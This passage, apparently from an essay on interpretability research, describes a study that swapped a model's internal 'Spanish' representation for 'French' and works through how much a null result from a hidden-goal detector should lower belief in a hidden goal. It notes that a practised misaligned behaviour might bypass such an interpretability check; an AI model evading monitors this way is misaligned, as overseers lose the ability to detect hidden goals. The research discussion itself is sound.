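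Even when the right word appears, changing it may have no effect on some behaviours. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the representation of *Spanish* with that of *French*. The model then named French as the language and gave a French author when asked for a famous one, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Its routine use of the language evidently relied on something else. They acknowledge that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way.

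The positive controls give some idea of how strong the evidence from a null result is. In a hypothetical case, a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a goal of this kind, and the method detects the goal in 80% of models that have one and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But the 80% comes from models deliberately trained to have a goal. If the method detects only 20% of goals that arise by themselves, the same null result lowers the chance only to about 9%. The researcher cannot learn which detection rate applies from experiments on planted goals.
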